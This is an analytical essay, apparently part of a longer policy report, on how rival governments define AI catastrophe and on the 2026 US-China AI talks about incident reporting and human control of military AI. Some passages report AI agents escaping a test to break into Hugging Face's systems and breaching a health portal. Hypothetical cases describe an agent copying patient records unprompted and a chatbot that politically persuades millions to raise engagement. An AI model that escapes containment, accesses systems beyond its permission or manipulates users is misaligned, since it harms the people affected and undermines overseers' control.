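Other explanations account for more of the detail. The EU bases much of its legislation on its power to regulate a common market, which is why its definition of public danger includes an odd phrase about the market. California can regulate companies but has no army or foreign ministry, so its law describes dangers in terms of crimes, injuries and property. Rivalry also matters. The Standard reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named American models as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. American officials have similar suspicions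 about Chinese models. Each side sees the other's AI as part of the danger, and two rival democracies might well do the same.

Regime type does explain why a state may treat criticism of the government as a harm in itself. Trump came nearest to this in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he called ideological bias. The order affects only what the government buys, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company can't offer the public a model that endorses overthrowing the socialist system. That difference is large, but it concerns political content, not weapons, cyber attacks or machines that nobody can stop.

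Russia did not sign at Bletchley. Three weeks later, at an AI conference in Moscow, President Putin complained that Western systems often ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and he warned against letting foreigners monopolise the technology. He approved a revised national AI strategy in February 2024. The concerns in his speech match two threats named in the Shanghai agreement, foreign dominance and cultural harm. One speech isn't enough to establish what Russian officials would count as an AI catastrophe, but Putin evidently saw an immediate danger in what Russians learn about themselves from foreign models.

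### What Chinese researchers write and what the state enacts

Sheehan and Singer note that universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to Framework 2.0. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one of its best-known interpreters, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. China Daily reported his view that AI must stay under human control because a runaway system could threaten human survival.

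Other researchers are equally direct. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, writes of an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes planning for the worst case, with safety thresholds and backup systems. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, describe concerns they share with American experts. Xiao Qian fears that one government could mistake another's malfunctioning system for an attack. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers".

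These writers work at state institutions and are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Xiao and Sun write partly for Americans, and Xiao's criticism of Washington for treating AI as a race suits Beijing's diplomacy. But a Chinese researcher gains little by feigning fear of AI, and Weng was writing in a Chinese policy journal.

Sheehan and Singer call politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test a chatbot with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the first group on the list is violations of core socialist values. Officials were still drafting China's first compulsory safety standard for AI agents, which covers what companies must do about an agent that won't stop, when The Standard described it in September 2026. By then, companies had had to monitor their chatbots' political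 content for three years.

The state is moving closer to the researchers' view, though mainly on faults that engineers can already observe. Chinese regulators prefer narrow rules for particular technologies, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls "small-incision" legislation. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao (2026) sees the July 2026 rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a shift from broad principles to detailed requirements. The May policy on agents requires developers to get better at finding, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

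On 14 September 2026 TC260 released a third version of its framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes an updated list of risks within the same general structure. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo reports that the framework now covers agents with too many permissions, malicious instructions and leaked passwords. On 15 September, reporters asked a foreign ministry spokesman about American warnings that AI could kill everyone. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" but did not repeat that claim.

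Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The two governments, which his remark does not cover, are further from agreement. On loss of control, the American government has lately been moving away from the views of its own experts, while the Chinese government has moved closer to those of some of its experts.

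### Thin and thick in writing about technology

Scholars applied Walzer's distinction to computers long before chatbots. In a 1999 article, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom studied an internet discussion group about Thailand, whose members argued over criticism of Thai politicians and over whether everyone should write in Thai. He found that the internet had added a thin cosmopolitan culture that let strangers talk to one another, while the users kept their thick local cultures.

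In the 2000s the philosopher Rafael Capurro used Walzer's distinction in his work on intercultural information ethics, which compares how moral traditions deal with information technology. One of his subjects was privacy in Japan. Europeans often defend privacy as something owed to the individual, but Buddhist traditions treat the separate self as an illusion, so people in Japan who accept a similar rule may need other reasons for it. The American philosopher Charles Ess argued that such differing readings all point towards one shared norm. Walzer, who found only a family resemblance among principles of justice, would probably object that Ess assumes too much unity. Ess seems closer to the truth about AI catastrophes involving biological weapons, and Walzer about those involving manipulation.

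Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) how anyone could choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. One of his answers is an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons, and he considers human rights a candidate. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached this kind of agreement, but governments then disagreed about what the rights covered. Such disagreement matters more for a machine that has to act on the principles.

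*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and four co-authors, several of them Chinese, takes a more practical line. It argues that mistrust and misunderstanding between cultures often obstruct cooperation more than real disagreement does, and that countries can work together on particular problems without first agreeing on values. It recommends translating more documents and bringing researchers together. The official definitions support this view on weapons and cyber attacks, where countries differ more in their wording than in their concerns. But translation won't resolve the disagreement over political content, because a European who reads the Chinese measures in a perfect translation will still disagree with them, even if they understand the disagreement better.

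In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) gives a more suspicious account. The Tsinghua researcher, who does not use Walzer's terms, argues that governments and companies define AI risk to gain an advantage. In Dong's view, Americans stress existential risk from the most advanced models because that makes Silicon Valley indispensable, Europeans stress ethics because they are good at regulation, and China calls AI safety a global public good to challenge Western dominance. Dong concludes that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and favors letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

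Dong is surely right that definitions serve interests, but the account explains too little about the United States. By September 2025, when the article appeared, the federal government had stopped stressing existential risk, although Silicon Valley's interests had hardly changed. Walzer's view allows that an official may choose a convenient definition and also believe it, a possibility Dong's view mostly excludes.

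The word "thick" has acquired a second use in AI research. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues call for "thick models of value", representations of what people care about that are richer than a ranking of preferences. They want AI systems and institutions to distinguish lasting values from passing wishes. Explaining how rival societies read a common rule is a different project, though theirs would also face the question of whose values go into the model.

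A glossary may be the closest thing to Walzer's method in practice. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have compared definitions of AI terms since 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they set the official definitions side by side rather than looking for a lowest common denominator. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that in February 2025 they proposed twenty terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them. Dong, who took part, told China Daily that the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently. A glossary can't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but it can keep two negotiators from believing they have agreed on "control" when they mean different things by it.

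### The four questions

The Bletchley signatories gave no single reason why an AI catastrophe would be wrong, referring both to human rights and to "the good of all". In New Delhi, governments endorsed the Sanskrit saying that the world is one family. As Walzer would expect, a text meant for everyone used its hosts' idiom. Iranian and American officials could both accept the sentiment without having to say how they treat the people it counts as family.

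The texts define the harm differently, as an event in July 2026 illustrates. AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion killed nobody, so under California's definition it was a warning rather than a catastrophe. In China, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. European legislators had defined systemic risk broadly enough to include such an attack if its effects were large and could spread. Officials in all three places could call the event alarming, but only some could justify calling it the harm their rules are meant to prevent.

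Few governments have said what they would give up. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with over $500 million in annual revenue can easily afford. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. Chinese regulators can suspend a service. China's foreign ministry gives development and security equal weight, but Sheehan and Singer think Beijing currently favours development in both rhetoric and practice. None of these governments has offered to slow its own country's progress if a rival does the same, which is the kind of bargain the INF Treaty contained.

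The developer usually judges first, since it knows most about the model, and then reports to an authority at home. In California, it must report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York's limit is 72 hours, which GCSP would like all governments to adopt. European developers report to the EU's AI Office. China relies on security assessments and outside testing under state standards. Unlike the American developer Anthropic, it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. California's emergency office and China's Cyberspace Administration have no duty to tell each other what they learn.

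## The US-China talks of 2026: incidents, human control and the name of the technology

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In November, by the American account, their presidents agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes. Neither government has published a definition of an incident or explained what taking part requires, so each can still decide what it has promised.

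### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China misused the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on one narrow point, that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The rule needs less interpretation than most because only a few people in each country can order a nuclear launch, but it leaves open how far a president may rely on an automated warning of incoming missiles.

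The next talks took place under a different American president, and trade officials ran them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had discussed AI for the first time within their trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the discussion, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

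Xi then spent three days in Washington, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts. They match almost clause for clause, except that the White House wrote "SI" where China's State Council wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said the talks could cover agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of people outside government. China's risk framework lists much the same dangers, so Beijing had little reason to object to the agenda.

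In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned his audience to have no illusions about how far the two countries differed.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called US export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

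Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, just before their meeting with Putin. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the subjects of the three-way declaration that followed, and AI is not among them. The news about AI came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

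It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News wrote that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. News coverage in English and Chinese seems to contain no report of a meeting on the 27th or of any result. Officials were preparing the round inside the trade consultations, so they could have held it without much publicity, or postponed it until Trump and Xi met again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

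### What it takes to be involved

Bessent gave the fullest account of the military understanding in a single sentence, saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that neither country should let the technology carry out major military actions on its own. The interview is in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

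The two halves of that sentence set different rules. Many warships have guns that can track and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Putting an AI system in control of such a gun would break a rule that covers every military decision, but probably not one that covers only major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. They also have not explained how anyone would check compliance.

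VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says the two countries should prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz that also recalls the 2024 nuclear understanding from Lima, reports that the ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. The account is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it. The 2026 understanding is therefore broader than the Lima one but much weaker, since a Chinese general who ignored it would not be violating anything his government had published.

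Earlier documents suggest that both militaries would interpret the rule loosely. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on such weapons, China defined them by five features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off would fall outside that definition.

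Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to depend on its recommendations. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but may not control it. The American armed forces face the same temptation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand their use of AI and drones.

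Each government has its own reasons for wanting people in command. China's Communist Party has insisted since Mao that the party commands the gun. The American constitution makes an elected president commander-in-chief, and American military law holds officers responsible for what their forces do. A weapon that started a war on its own would violate all of these principles. The two governments therefore seem to share a real commitment, though each is committed to its own chain of command. A promise to protect those chains of command would not stop either government from ordering an attack.

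Each government publicised a rule that would constrain its rival at least as much as itself. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). His version is wider than Bessent's in one respect, because it covers civilian laboratories as well as armies, and most of the laboratories with the most advanced models are American. Bessent's version covers only armies, including one that hopes to gain an advantage from speed.

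### Super intelligence or artificial intelligence

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence" instead. After the September summit he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. According to Mint, Beijing replied that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". This reply did not commit Beijing to adopting the new name, and the Chinese texts continued to use the term "AI".

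Part of the difference comes from language. In English, "artificial" can suggest something fake, as in artificial flowers. The usual Chinese term, *rengong zhineng*, means intelligence made by people, and *rengong* does not suggest fakeness in the same way. A Chinese official therefore has less reason to find the old name insulting to the technology.

The new name also has an older meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and many of them fear losing control of such a system. The White House uses the word for all AI, presumably including software that sorts photographs. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for a ban on artificial superintelligence. An interpreter who knew only the White House's usage might tell a Chinese official that she wants to ban all AI.

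The two names have caused no problems so far, because both texts clearly refer to the same dialogue. They could matter once officials have to decide what to report through the incident channel. Suppose an ordinary medical chatbot tells thousands of people to take the wrong dose of a drug. A government that preferred to keep quiet could argue that the chatbot was not super intelligent, so its failure was not an "SI incident".

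### The United Nations and the pace of development

At the Shenzhen summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide bodies and not to every rule. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests he would accept only rules that did little to slow the United States.

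Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was closer to the American model, and whether China had changed its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should have the main role, but added that talks with Washington were also an important pathway, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In November a spokeswoman was asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She answered that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, as China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

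The two governments are closer on the pace of development, because neither wants to slow down. Bessent said the United States was ahead and had to stay there. Xi's formula on human control sets no limit on how capable a system may become, and Beijing objects to American chip controls because they hold its companies back. Some Americans do want to slow down. Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, in addition to the ban, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves.

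The two governments could agree on particular duties without either creating a worldwide regulator or leaving AI without rules. Abiri suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already proposed exchanging methods for testing models at that stage, and since 2023 Chinese companies have had to assess their chatbots before offering them to the public. The two governments could probably compare tests of whether models help users with biological weapons, but they would have less to discuss about the Chinese tests for political content.

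### Liu Chong's alternative to a red line

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security. He proposes that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response, instead of a fixed red line.

A red line has well-known drawbacks. Officials have to draw it before they know what the technology will do. A company or an army may feel free to do anything just short of it. Once someone crosses it, the other government has to react strongly or look weak, which gives everyone a motive to deny that anything happened. Levels of response allow a smaller reaction to a smaller event. A technical note between engineers might be enough if an agent escaped from a test and did no damage, but ministers might need to talk if an agent shut down part of a power grid.

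Nuclear safety offers a precedent for such levels. Since 1990 governments have rated accidents at nuclear plants on an international scale from one to seven, which lets Chinese and American engineers compare events quickly. But only the country where an accident happens has the power to choose its level. Japan first rated the March 2011 accident at Fukushima at level four, then raised it to five, and then to seven a month after the tsunami.

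The shared terms would be harder to settle for AI, because there is no unit for loss of control as there is for radiation. Chinese and Western officials already use "loss of control" to mean different things. If each side rated incidents by its own definitions, the same event could be rated two in Washington and five in Beijing. Liu's proposal therefore depends on the two sides slowly comparing their glossaries and acknowledging where the definitions differ.

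Fixed lines are still useful. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, for example, works as a public commitment because it is so narrow. Governments could keep a few such lines where they agree completely on what counts as crossing them, and use levels for everything else.

### An agent in a health portal

Australia has said that an agent built by OpenAI breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's report on the proposed channel. Australia is a close American ally that shares intelligence with Washington, so it could expect an honest answer. Suppose instead that a test in California goes wrong and a similar agent, without being told to, breaks into a Chinese province's health portal and copies the records of 200,000 patients.

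The two governments would give fairly similar reasons for calling this wrong. Both could first object that the patients' illnesses are private. Chinese officials would add that foreign software had entered a state system, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 treats data protection as a matter of national security. American officials would say much the same if the agent were Chinese. Since 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give Chinese companies health data on more than 10,000 Americans. Whatever their traditions teach about privacy, both governments now see large sets of medical records as something a rival could exploit.

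They would find it harder to agree on what kind of harm had occurred. The specialists VOA interviewed use different criteria. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely reason for an alert, and the break-in fits that description. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as a cyber attack that shuts down a hospital, and copied records might not reach that level. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A provincial official can't tell from the portal's records which of the two has happened, and a spy would also say that an agent had done it.

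The United States has been on the other side of such an argument. In 2015 American officials blamed China for stealing the government personnel office's files on more than 21 million people. China later said that criminals had done it without state involvement, but few people in Washington believed this. A state claiming that an AI agent had caused harm by accident would need better evidence than its own denial.

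Each side would have to give that evidence to the other. To prove that nobody ordered the break-in, the American company would have to hand over logs that show how its agent works, and Washington does not want Beijing to learn from American models. The province would have to describe the security flaw in its portal to a foreign government whose intelligence agencies might exploit it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects such sensitive information.

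The company would probably be the first to judge an incident, if it noticed it. Triolo says each country needs a system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two countries must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Technical staff can begin to send messages only after that. Even then, the channel would carry one government's account to the other, and nobody would have authority to investigate in both countries.

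An incident channel also works only if officials answer it, and they are least inclined to do so when it is most useful. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, and its defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

### A hypothetical case of mass persuasion

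As a second example, suppose a company in California offers a free chatbot in Chinese. Students abroad use it, and so do many people in China who get around the state's internet controls. The system has learned that users stay longer when it argues with them about politics. Over one spring, it persuades several million users that they should elect their provincial governors. It tells few lies, and nobody at the company intended this.

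Beijing could report this as a serious incident, because a foreign AI system had changed the political views of millions of people without its developers planning or noticing it. An American official could accept that description and still deny that anything had gone wrong. The two governments would answer the first of the four questions differently. Beijing would see harm to political stability and to China's right to run its own affairs in conversations that Washington would see as people making up their minds.

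If the chatbot were Chinese and persuaded American students that Taiwan should join the mainland, Washington would be much less relaxed. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The law's supporters feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data and secretly influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but based its decision on the danger to data rather than on the content. So the American government recognises a danger in foreign persuasion, but it is mainly concerned with covert influence by foreign governments. It would have trouble acting against an argument that a company made openly and for its own reasons.

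The two governments therefore see the harm differently. Beijing objects to the conclusion that people should elect their leaders, whoever argues for it, while Washington objects to concealment and foreign direction and might not mind the same conclusion from an honest source. They would agree about some cases in between. If an AI system falsely told a city that a dam had burst, and people died in the rush to escape, both would call that a disaster.

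A remedy would require each government to give up something it regards as essential. Beijing would ask the company to block Chinese users or stop discussing Chinese politics. An American court would probably strike down an order to stop discussing politics, because the constitution protects political speech. In the reverse case, Washington would ask who had designed the chatbot's answers about Taiwan. Beijing's rules require chatbots to follow its political line, so it would hardly find the answer scandalous.

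Neither government would accept the other's authority to decide what content is harmful, either. In China the Cyberspace Administration decides, and in the United States the courts make the final decision. If Beijing sent an alert about the Californian chatbot, Washington would most likely reply that it had come through the wrong channel. The two governments could avoid that exchange by defining an incident as something AI does to computer systems or physical things, much as the UN's cyber norms do. That definition would exclude the false alarm about the dam unless they added it by name.

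### Position in the race as a rival explanation

These differences may have less to do with morality than with who is ahead in AI. On this view, the United States leads, so it rejects any rule that would help China catch up. China is behind, so it praises openness, complains about chip controls and prefers the UN, where it can count on votes from many countries that also want better access. If China were ahead instead, this view implies that each country would make the arguments the other makes now.

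The events of November fit this idea well. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, a view of safety that requires no concession from the leader. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, said at a discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. China's conduct in other areas also supports the idea. Beijing condemns exclusive groups in AI, but it dominates the processing of rare earths and restricted their export in 2025.

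But a country's position in the race doesn't settle which rules it will want. In March 2024, when the United States was also ahead, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. China co-sponsored it, and that July the United States in turn backed a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI. Neither resolution was binding, so both were easy to support. Even so, in two years the United States went from sponsoring a UN text on safety to denouncing globalist regulation, while still in the lead. The president had changed, and so had the governing party's view of international bodies.

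The early nuclear age is a stronger test because the positions were reversed, with the leading country favouring an international body and its rival opposing it. In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and to inspect them. The Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in and asked for a ban on the weapons first. Self-interest can explain both cases, since the American plan would have frozen an American lead in nuclear weapons and Beijing hopes that the UN would spread the American advantage in AI to other countries. But that explanation depends on what the body would do, so a government's position in the race does not predict its policy by itself.

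Self-interest explains most of the health portal case. Each government would want to protect its people's data and its own secrets, and each would demand openness from the other while refusing to offer it. A reader who knew only which country had built the agent could predict nearly everything both governments would say.

It explains much less of the persuasion case. China's political rules burden its companies, which have to test their models for opinions while trying to catch up. Protection of political speech would similarly stop an American government from suppressing a chatbot that was damaging its relations with Beijing. Neither policy helps a country win a race. The Chinese policy does serve the Communist Party's much older interest in staying in power. We can't tell from the talks whether it also expresses what Chinese people think about order and dissent, because only officials took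 part.

The two explanations would predict different things if Chinese laboratories took a clear lead. Washington might then come to favor shared rules. Beijing might become less willing to work through the UN, but it would have no new reason to let a chatbot recommend elections.
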